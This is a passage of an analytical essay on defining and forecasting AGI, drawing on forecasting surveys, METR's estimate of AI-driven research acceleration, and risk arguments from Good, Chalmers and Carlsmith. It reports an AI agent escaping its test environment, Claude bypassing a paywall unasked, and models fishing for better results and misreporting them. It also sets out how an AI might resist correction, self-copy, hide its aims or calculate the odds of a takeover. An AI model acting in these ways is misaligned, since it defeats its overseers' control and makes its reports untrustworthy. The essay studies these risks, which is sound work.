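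Metaculus also hosts questions about what will have happened "five years after AGI". Forecasters gave a 1% chance of human extinction and a median forecast of 39.7% for the US employment rate. Both numbers are hard to interpret without knowing which definition of AGI marks the start of the five years.

Some forecasting questions avoid defining AGI by asking whether a company will claim to have built it. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI, and the answer was no. Such questions are easy to check, but they only forecast what a company will say publicly. Brockman's remarks at the Astra launch would have made even this kind of question harder to resolve, because they fell somewhere between a company's claim and a personal opinion.

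### Forecasts that name their milestone

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses the word "AGI" but gives it a detailed test. The institute surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records at predicting world events) in April and May. It defined AGI as an AI system on sale to the public that does both of the following:

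- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The institute uses professionals' performance in 2025 as the baseline, which addresses Altman's complaint that the nature of work keeps changing. It also made a panel the judge, so AGI counts as having arrived when more than half the panel agrees that it exists.

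The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it did, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

Combining the two medians gives only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), though 2050 is easily misreported as the year by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which happens around 2057 if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is rough because the two medians may come from different people.

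Even the institute's summary is imprecise. A footnote in the same article describes the milestone as AI that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI automates AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent, mostly avoids "AGI" in its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use two milestones instead. A "superhuman AI researcher" is good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. In November they all thought the first would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave the second a 35–65% chance of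 arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Their main new evidence was an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic.

Because both groups describe what they mean, a reader can tell that they disagree about more than definitions. Beating top experts is harder than beating the 90th percentile, yet the AI Futures Project expects the harder achievement decades earlier. The panel's conditions explain some of the gap, since its AGI has to be on sale, affordable and accepted by most panellists, and a company could keep a powerful system private for a while. The panel also answered before the advances of the summer and autumn. It is hard to explain more than 20 years with these differences, though, so most of the gap must come from different views about how fast AI will improve.

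A shared milestone can also show that a disagreement is small. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He and the AI Futures Project sound very different, but their probabilities may be quite close.

Specific forecasts can also prove right or wrong quickly. The institute's panel predicted the length of the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from a starting point of 1.5. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance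 of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. The Navier–Stokes problem is one of those problems, so the more confident group already looks more accurate.

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored many such forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, and experts somewhat less. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly company leaders, and only slightly so. He could not have found this from forecasts that gave only a date for AGI, because most of those dates are still in the future and people would dispute whether the rest were right.

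### Two forecasters who agree

In this invented example, Ruth and Karim expect the same AI developments in the same years, while Lena expects slower progress.

| Milestone | Ruth and Karim expect it in | Lena expects it in |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most office tasks as well as an average employee | 2027 | 2033 |
| AI does all the research at a leading AI company | 2029 | 2041 |
| AI beats top experts at every cognitive task | 2033 | 2050 |
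| AI and robots can do every job, including physical ones | 2041 | 2070 |

A journalist asks Ruth and Karim when AGI will arrive. Ruth uses the term for the first milestone on the list and says 2027. Karim uses it for the last and says 2041. They already agree about AI, so no discovery about it could bring their dates together, but the journalist might describe them as an optimist arguing with a sceptic. Averaging their answers would be even more misleading, because it gives 2034, a year in which neither expects anything on the list to happen.

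The opposite mistake, taking disagreement for agreement, is harder to notice. Lena uses "AGI" as Ruth does, so she says 2033. A fourth forecaster, Omar, shares Ruth and Karim's expectations but uses the term only for the third milestone, so he also says 2033. Lena and Omar seem to agree, although she expects AI to beat top experts 17 years later than he does. A government that asked only for their AGI dates would have no reason to look for this difference.

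Real comparisons usually mix both problems. 80,000 Hours lists the dates by which five groups saw a 25% chance of AGI, ranging from 2026 for company leaders to 2047 for superforecasters who answered in 2022. The company leaders had no clear definition, and the AI researchers used Grace's "every task" definition, so their dates are hard to compare. The other three groups, including the superforecasters, used Metaculus's four conditions. Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters in this group, gave a date of about 2029. The gap between 2029 and 2047 can't come from the definition, though it may come partly from the release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts.

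### What a precise milestone can cost

An AI can meet a precise criterion without having the effect that made people interested in the criterion. For example, it could explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* without changing the economy. The effect can also come first. In *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, one forecaster objects to asking first whether AGI will arrive and then whether it will cause a catastrophe, because a catastrophe could happen before AI meets the definition of AGI. The forecaster would rather predict something closer to the danger, such as the point after which people can no longer prevent a catastrophe.

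Finding a good measure is difficult even for specialists. The AI Futures Project used to forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder" by extrapolating METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for programming that a company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call it a huge weakness that nobody knows what task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

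Their milestones also lack a practical test. A company is unlikely to dismiss its whole research staff to show that it could, so outsiders would have to guess what it would do if it had to choose. "Virtually all" is also one of the phrases Ajeya Cotra complained about.

Detailed criteria create technicalities too. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". The Forecasting Research Institute reduces this risk by letting its panel vote, but the forecast then partly predicts how a few hundred people will use a word.

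Changing the milestone also makes it harder to follow opinion over time. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence fell by 13 years between Grace's 2022 and 2023 surveys. Because the question stayed the same, researchers could see that ChatGPT and its rivals had changed people's expectations. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), an earlier survey in the same tradition, found a 50% date of 2060 in late 2019. It could also show that first-time respondents held views similar to those of earlier respondents.

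Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) shows that the median forecast for the harder question was April 2030 in early 2025. The median moved back to June 2033 by October, was still as late as April 2033 in February 2026, and then fell to November 2030. The criteria did not cause these swings, but new forecasters joining may have contributed. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* therefore follows named individuals, some of whom expected AGI later as 2025 went on and then earlier again in 2026.

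But such a series depends much more on keeping the criteria fixed than on the label. Grace's series has never needed the word "AGI", and Metaculus could rename its questions without losing any data. The loss would be greater for informal records of what people have said about AGI, because the word is often all the statements have in common. Those are also the records in which readers are most likely to confuse changes of mind with changes of definition.

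The more serious problem is that forecasts become harder to communicate. People want one date, and even one date is easy to misunderstand. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues had to add a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecast with four milestones, a probability for each and a condition about deliberate slowdowns takes much more attention to follow. Mowshowitz lists six things that people may be counting down to, from a particular capability to the death of everyone, and thinks there are good reasons to care about all of them, but few news headlines have room for six dates.

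Even so, the scenario's extra detail made it possible to check the forecast's progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) used the scenario's numbers to estimate that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They revised this to about 75% in July 2026. Readers who remembered only the year in the title could not tell whether the forecast was on track.

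### When dropping the word helps

Dropping "AGI" makes a forecast more precise when the forecaster has used the word instead of specifying a test. Without the term, Benaich would have to say what he expects to happen in 2027, and Brockman would have to say what is 70–80% complete. Dropping it also helps when someone collects dates from several people. Asking them all about the same milestones would have exposed the false dispute between Ruth and Karim and the false consensus between Lena and Omar.

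Dropping the term makes little difference to a forecast that already has a good criterion. The institute's panel could call its milestone "AGI" or "milestone B" and the test would be the same, though a neutral name might stop some forecasters from basing their answers on the title instead of the criteria. Replacing "AGI" with "superintelligence", or with a phrase such as "most professions", doesn't help unless the forecaster also explains how to check whether the milestone has been reached.

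"AGI 2027" could even keep the term "AGI". Benaich could predict that, by 31 December 2027, more than half of the institute's panel will agree that AGI exists under the institute's definition. He could mark this bold forecast as a hit or a miss in January 2028.

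## Whether any single capability threshold matters

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found fault with every kind of AGI definition, argued in AI Snake Oil in May 2025 that "AGI is not a milestone", because neither AI's properties nor its effects will suddenly change when it reaches whatever level people decide to call AGI. If they are right, even a carefully worded forecast of AGI is not worth making, and people who drop the word lose very little.

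### Why AGI is unlike the atomic bomb

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a real milestone because nobody could doubt that it had exploded and because its effects were immediate. It helped to end the Second World War and changed relations between states. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to disagree about whether AGI has arrived, and they expect its effects to take decades, although many people expect it to be a milestone like the bomb.

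They imagine a much more competent version of o3, the OpenAI model that some commentators were then calling AGI. This version always finds the right web page and can run any code it needs. If asked to play chess, it downloads a chess program and wins. It would arguably meet several definitions of AGI, but it couldn't learn from experience without retraining. They think it would probably fail badly at many real-world tasks and that its release would not transform the economy.

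They expect slow effects because of diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and institutions after its invention. *AI as Normal Technology*, their longer essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Narayanan's slides of the same title divide the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build products with it, such as an AI code editor. Some people adopt the products early, and eventually society adapts to them. The later stages depend on training workers, reorganising firms and changing laws, which better models don't do by themselves.

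Narayanan and Kapoor point out that growth in the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% a year. It was remarkable because it lasted for decades. Even at 3% a year, an economy would be more than four times as large after 50 years, without any one year standing out.

They apply the same reasoning to the race between the United States and China. Knowledge of how to build AI spreads quickly, and they put Chinese companies at most 6 to 12 months behind. A lead of a few months matters little if countries take decades to benefit from the technology. They also call a "Manhattan Project for AGI" misguided, partly because nobody would know when it had succeeded.

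### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people confuse capability with power when they fear that an AI could be dangerous before it spreads through the economy. They define capability as the ability to solve specified tasks correctly, which belongs to the AI system, and power as the ability to change the environment, which depends on what people let the system do.

They argue that Dario Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes both capabilities, such as proving unsolved theorems, and forms of power, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. An AI has that power only if somebody gives it an account, a budget and access to a laboratory. They therefore deny that people would lose the ability to stay in control at some level of capability. They expect businesses to have strong reasons to supervise AI, and want regulation to strengthen those reasons where necessary.

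The distinction is useful, but a capable system can gain some power that nobody meant to give it. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face first had to break out of its testing environment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports Anthropic's account of a milder case, in which Claude, without being asked to, bypassed a paywall to collect vote counts in Georgia during an internal project.

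Narayanan and Kapoor could call these failures of security, which people can fix. But stronger models need stronger security, so capability affects how hard it is to limit an AI's power. There is still no fixed threshold, because an AI becomes hard to contain when its abilities exceed the defences around it, and that point moves when people improve or neglect those defences.

### Three claims in one

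Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a company's announcement of AGI is "not an actionable event" and has no implications for businesses, safety or policy. The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was an exception when they wrote this, but it no longer applied by the time Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

In their essay, they doubt that AI can speed up AI research without limit, because progress also needs computing power, real-world data and original ideas. But they concede that they could be wrong and that recursive self-improvement might bring "some discontinuities in impact", so they want early warning systems for it.

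So "AGI is not a milestone" combines three claims:

- AI's capabilities will not change discontinuously.
- AI's effects on the world will not change discontinuously.
- The word "AGI" does not pick out a discontinuity in either.

The claim about the word could be true even if the other two are false. For example, a dramatic change might come at a point that no definition of AGI describes.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

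AI research is the most likely source of a discontinuity in capability, because AI that improves AI could accelerate its own progress. The evaluator METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 looking for signs of this, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

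The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Alternative ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
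| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

Readers can't check the rest of the case because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

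METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The cause matters because a speed-up from AI could compound, whereas one from buying more chips lasts only while there is money to buy them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but thought other factors had probably mattered more than AI in late 2025. That fits an earlier report, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found in April that three of four measures of capability had accelerated and credited reasoning models, a new type of product.

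Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% because companies also use computing power to test ideas. He uses a model in which:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labour and research compute makes it twice as fast. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to buy more research compute as AI made its researchers more productive. Once he allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. But if Anthropic bought the extra compute because of AI, AI was still an indirect cause, so the disagreement is partly about how to assign credit.

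### Assistance and invention

A better test of full automation is whether AI can invent something useful by itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models to devise a new method of post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of specialised chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. In that method, an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

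OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Its method made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. The model also seems to have copied existing methods. Owen and Bye found that the method from Anthropic's Fable 5 had not produced an improvement, contrary to the model's output.

Both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation made their results look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. A researcher using either model would have had to check everything it reported.

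Newer models, whose training data probably included the human paper, did better but still did not match it. The models therefore had difficulty carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one. The experiment covers only one invention, so it can't show how often AI would succeed at others.

These results are consistent with METR's, because AI can save researchers a lot of time on code and experiments without inventing methods itself. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that faster coding has a limited effect if other work is the bottleneck. If half of a researcher's time goes on work that AI can't speed up, even instantaneous coding will at most double what the researcher gets done.

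### A faster trend or a jump

Doubling the rate of progress is a large change but not a discontinuity, because AI still passes through the same levels of ability, only sooner. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos appeared, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. Including Anthropic's internal models rules out that interpretation and reveals a faster trend.

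The absence of a sudden jump is only limited reassurance, because AI progress could still speed up greatly. If AI progressed at its original pace for a year and the pace then doubled every year, four years would bring 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 years' worth of progress at the original pace, without any single day that marked the change.

An important threshold could also be invisible at the time. The comparison with the bomb leaves out an example from nuclear physics, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. Each splitting atom causes an average of *k* more atoms to split, and the reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Suppose, for illustration, that each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce another improvement *k* times as large. If *k* is 0.9, the improvements shrink and their total approaches ten times the first one. If *k* is 1.1, they keep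 growing until some resource runs out.

After one round, the difference is only between 0.9 and 1.1, which would be hard to detect when estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9. *k* would also depend on the whole research process, including the chips, the staff and how hard the remaining problems are, so testing a model would not be enough to measure it.

Even a numerical threshold is hard to observe. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible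 that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also report that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure.

All this supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about observability. It is much weaker support for the idea that no threshold matters, because an event can be important without being obvious.

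Narayanan's position has become more specific. In July 2026, he said in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan 2026) that viewing AI as a normal technology was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurred. In September, after Anthropic published a chart showing how much of its research was done by AI, he warned against equating the automation of tasks with faster progress, or faster progress with an intelligence explosion. He expects that even if all tasks are automated, people will still have the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify.

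METR's estimate is some evidence that automating tasks sped up progress at Anthropic, at least on benchmarks. It doesn't show that the later steps will follow. But Narayanan also said that human control can break down at "full RSI", a closed loop in which AI improves AI without people. He considers it a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power used. So Narayanan, who rejected AGI as a milestone, thinks that another threshold may matter a great deal.

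### Effects outside the laboratory

Software engineering is a good place to look for sudden effects, because AI is especially good at it and few regulations slow its adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, argue that the evidence is already strong enough to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it reaches a certain threshold. They describe the work as a sandwich in which people decide what to build, write the software and then deliver it. AI compresses the middle layer, but better models won't be enough to automate the other two.

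Some companies say AI has let them cut staff. In February 2026 the payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs, and its founder said AI had made a new way of working possible. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such stories as "AI washing", in which companies attribute cuts to AI that have other causes.

By September, according to Narayanan, AI was writing nearly all the code at many companies. Software output did not explode and engineers did not become obsolete, though a year earlier many people had hoped or feared that both would follow. He says teams release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether its users are better off. This is what the sandwich would predict, but Narayanan has a theory to defend, so independent measurements would be stronger evidence.

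Better scores don't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it would expect of an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index.

The evidence is less favourable to the claim that diffusion takes decades. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8 times in the part of 2026 he covers. Customers are therefore adopting AI quickly, and at a rising rate. But revenue measures what customers pay, and they may pay for a tool long before they reorganise their work enough to benefit much from it.

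AI might also remove some of the obstacles to its own diffusion. Astra, for example, can use a firm's existing software through the screen. Unlike electricity, which could not rewire a factory, AI can do some of the work needed to integrate it into a business. The blogger oliviahelens objects more generally in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that gradual effects don't prove that AI resembles earlier technologies.

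Faster research would also weaken the argument about international competition. If progress doubles in speed, a country that stays six months behind lacks what used to be a year's progress. Narayanan and Kapoor can still say that the lead matters little in factories and hospitals. But they did not analyse military AI in the essay, and an army might use a new capability much sooner than a hospital would.

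So far, the experience of software companies supports the claim that AI's effects don't arrive suddenly, even where it is widely used. But the AI in these companies still works with people, so a sudden change could come later. Narayanan goes further and denies that any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work, though he takes recursive self-improvement seriously.

### Whether AGI names the threshold

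Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AGI might arrive while AI was still far from recursive self-improvement, "or vice versa". Later events fit this well. Brockman and Huang announced AGI in September 2026, when AI still could not do the most important parts of AI research by itself. Meanwhile, AI was apparently accelerating research at Anthropic, whether or not anyone called its models AGI.

This independence is limited, because a system that met Hassabis's definition could do AI research, as people can, though it might be too slow or expensive to replace the researchers. The arrival of AGI under a strict definition is therefore a rough latest date for AI capable of automating research, which is of some use to forecasters. The looser definitions, under which o3 might already qualify, don't provide such a date.

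But a latest possible date is of little use as a warning. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for missing the possibility that AI research would accelerate substantially before AI had fully automated it. A government that waited for AGI in Hassabis's sense could miss such an acceleration, whereas one that monitored the speed of research would at least be measuring the relevant change.

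## What arguments about AI risk need from the term

Many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe depend on AI crossing some threshold, which people have often called "AGI". If Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong and thresholds do matter, dropping the word could hide them. But dropping it would do little harm to an argument that can be restated in terms of the ability it depends on.

### Good's intelligence explosion

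The statistician I. J. Good published the classic argument in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

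Good thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and that this would probably happen before 2000, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. He called the machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Many quotations stop there, but a passage from a later book on Bookmate includes his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

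In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) sets out the argument in steps. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse.

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.
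4. Therefore there will be AI++.

Each step assumes that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate effort prevents it. Chalmers also shows how much faster the process could be if the machines gained speed as well as intelligence. Suppose each generation takes two years of its designers' own working time to build a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. The generations then take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, for a total of no more than four years. Ten generations would take slightly less than that, and the tenth would be about 2.6 times as intelligent as the original designers (1.1¹⁰). Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would eventually stop the process.

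The first step is a forecast of AGI in a modest sense. The whole argument also assumes that intelligence can be compared on one scale, a simplification that Chalmers later considers dropping. That assumption is hard to apply to systems with jagged capabilities. A system that beats every mathematician but can't manage a small shop isn't clearly above or below an average human, so nobody could say whether it was AI, AI+ or neither.

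But Good's reasoning uses only one of the "intellectual activities" in his definition. His argument can do without both AGI and a single scale:

- AI becomes better than people at designing AI.
- It uses this ability to design AI that is better still at designing AI, and the gains don't shrink too quickly.
- AI that is better at designing AI is also better at other things that matter, such as science and persuasion.

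Researchers can test for the ability in the first premise, as Epoch AI did when it asked two models to invent a training method. The last premise is easy to overlook because words such as "ultraintelligent" and "AGI" already imply it. Without it, the explosion might produce a system that was extremely good at AI engineering but very bad at everything else. That would fall short of the "fundamental discontinuity in human history" described by Thorstad, a philosopher who examines the hypothesis critically.

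The LessWrong essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal* describes one way the last premise could fail. AI that improved itself very quickly would have to learn about people mostly without interacting with them, and might not become better than people at strategy. The essay calls this unlikely but possible. So restating Good's argument without "AGI" reveals a premise that needs its own evidence.

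"AGI" is more useful for the step from AI to AI+. *The Problem* argues, much as Gubrud did in 1997, that a machine able to match people would in practice surpass them. Transistors, for instance, can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. That doesn't mean a machine would think that much faster, but existing models already write much faster than people. But they gained this speed without first mastering every human task, so AI could have the same advantage in research well before it was AGI.

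### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes a more detailed argument that doesn't require an intelligence explosion. It concerns AI systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** They outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
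- **Agentic planning.** They make and carry out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Their models of the world are good enough to show what they would gain from having power over people.

A system can have some of these properties without the others. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plans but represents nothing beyond the board, so it has no strategic awareness. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't planning in Carlsmith's sense unless it chose the words to further an objective of its own.

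Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Where a threshold enters |
|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | The three properties |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | No new threshold |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | No fixed level, though AI that can deceive its testers makes this more likely |
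| 4. Some of them seek power and cause, say, over $1 trillion of damage | An amount of damage, not an ability |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Enough ability to overcome human resistance |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | None, since this is a judgement of value |

Carlsmith thought the first premise was about 65% likely and all six together about 5%, and he raised the combined estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. The original figures imply roughly an 8% chance that the other five premises hold if the first does (0.05 / 0.65), so most of his doubt was about what would happen after people could build such systems.

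He says that advanced capability doesn't require AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence, and that many smaller systems working together could have it. In a footnote he complains that people sometimes use "AGI" to mean little more than "the big AI thing". He admits that his own standard is imprecise too, and says he would favour a more exact one based on machines doing roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is close to many definitions of AGI, but he doesn't think AI must reach it to be dangerous.

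The table has two ability thresholds, and the term "AGI" tends to merge them. The first premise sets a deliberately low threshold, which covers any AI whose attempts to gain power would be worth worrying about, including some systems that might not be very threatening. The fifth premise sets a much higher one. Carlsmith doubts that any single level of capability is both necessary and sufficient for the risk. Someone who says "AGI could end humanity" may mean that AGI is the level at which the worry starts or the level at which people would lose, and the two claims need different evidence.

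### When people can't correct an AI

Carlsmith's fifth premise depends on people failing to correct AI that seeks power. With most technologies, people learn from accidents. Planes crashed and rockets exploded, and engineers improved the next ones. The argument that this could fail with AI is short:

1. Some AI will have aims that conflict with people's.
2. If it can defeat every attempt to correct it, people can't fix its aims after they discover the conflict.
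3. So people have to get its aims right before it can do this, without learning from failure in the usual way.

The threshold here is the ability to avoid, resist or escape correction. In an easy case Carlsmith gives, a laboratory notices that an AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the AI down. It would be much harder to remove an AI that had copied itself to an unknown number of computers around the world. To copy itself like this, an AI needs to be good at hacking, hiding and obtaining computing power, but it doesn't need to be good at most other human work.

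As with containment, this threshold depends on people's defences, which by then may include other AI systems. A definition of AGI that only compares AI with people doesn't account for those defences.

Weak AI that misbehaves usually gets caught, and Carlsmith thinks these early warnings should worry people but may not be enough. More capable AI is better at predicting what people will detect, and training a model not to lie may teach it only to avoid the lies that people can spot. A fall in bad behaviour could mean that the model's aims have improved or that it has become better at hiding them, so an AI approaching this threshold might appear to be getting safer.

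In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith adds that classic arguments assume AI could take over the world very easily and by many different routes. A weaker AI would face a harder choice between attempting a takeover and continuing to cooperate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and continued cooperation at 60. An attempt has an expected value of 100 times its chance of success, so it is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds 60%. If cooperation were worth 90, the chance would have to exceed 90%.

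An AI that was almost certain to succeed would have a reason to try in both cases. So the argument needs to assume little about what the AI wants if it is vastly superhuman, but much more if it only just counts as AGI.

### What risk researchers say instead

Risk researchers have coined several terms for the AI they worry about. One is "transformative AI", which means AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because the term defines AI by its effect, people can use it without agreeing on which abilities would produce that effect. This is useful in general discussions of the future but less useful in arguments about risk. Carlsmith points out that AI that disempowered humanity would automatically count as transformative, so the term describes the outcome he is trying to predict rather than its cause.

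"Takeover-capable AI" is more direct, since it refers to AI that could seize control of the world if it tried. But Ajeya Cotra writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that such AI is confusing to forecast, partly because it is unclear what counts as a takeover. Nobody can safely test for this capability in full, either.

Cotra prefers "self-sufficient AI", one of the milestones Toner lists. Her test is whether the AI systems could keep making copies of themselves if every human suddenly died. She chose it partly because AI that killed everyone before reaching this point would also destroy itself. In January 2026 she thought AI might pass this test within five years and probably would within ten. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee says AI might never pass it. The test is clear enough for them to see that they disagree. Cotra thinks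 the danger could begin before AI is self-sufficient, because AI might control the world while people still did its physical work.

*Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes the term "strategically superhuman" for AI agents that are better than the best groups of people at real-world strategy, which includes predicting what people will do, building coalitions, and gathering resources over several years. An AI could meet this definition even if it were useless at solving a Rubik's Cube by hand, because it could pay someone else to do it.

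The essay admits that this term is as vague as the others. In the comments, one reader objected that people will use AI to improve their own strategy, so the standard will keep rising and AI might never meet it, however powerful it becomes. Another doubted that a brilliant strategist on a laptop with no money would be a threat. The author replied that strategic ability includes having the resources to act, so such an AI wouldn't qualify. That answers the objection, but testers would then have to assess the AI's resources as well as the AI itself.

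The more technical terms in the glossary *What are the differences between AGI, transformative AI* include "APS-AI", for systems with Carlsmith's three properties, and "PASTA", short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". Both are fairly clear to anyone who knows what the letters mean.

None of these terms has fully replaced "AGI", partly because most of them include a theory about what makes AI dangerous. Someone who expects the danger to come from automated research has little use for a term about strategy. "Transformative AI" avoids this problem only by not specifying any abilities. People with different theories can all say "AGI", so they can keep talking to one another even if they mean different things by it. Newer terms also become less distinct with use. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review, notes that people often use "foundation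 model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably.

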